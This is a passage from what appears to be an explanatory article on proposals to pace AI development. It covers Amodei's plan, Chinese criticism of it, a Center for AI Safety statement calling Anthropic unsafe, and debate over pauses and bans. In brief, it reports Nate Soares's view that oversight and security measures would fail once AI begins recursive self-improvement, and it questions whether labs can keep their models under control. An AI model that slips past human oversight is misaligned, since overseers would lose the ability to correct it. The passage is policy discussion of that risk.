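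The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would combine pacing with restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models. These measures address American critics' objections but make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". In his November essay, however, Amodei welcomes one small step towards cooperation, the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

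### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, as well as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to its newsletter.

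The charge of inconsistency is fair, because Anthropic does both things, but it is harder to say whether this makes the company less safe than its rivals. Anthropic has published more about its research automation than any other lab and let METR contradict Anthropic's risk report. But the organisers are right that the February change removed the only promise that would have obliged Anthropic to stop regardless of what others did.

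In an essay twelve days later, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's good practices pressure others to copy them. He concedes in a footnote that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes the concession as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be first.

Others object to pacing because it allows development to continue. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thinks the security measures and oversight in the employees' letter would be useless once recursive self-improvement was properly under way. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports.

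Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might develop the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since his answer would show how much of his opposition comes from worry about rivals rather than confidence that Anthropic can keep its models under control.
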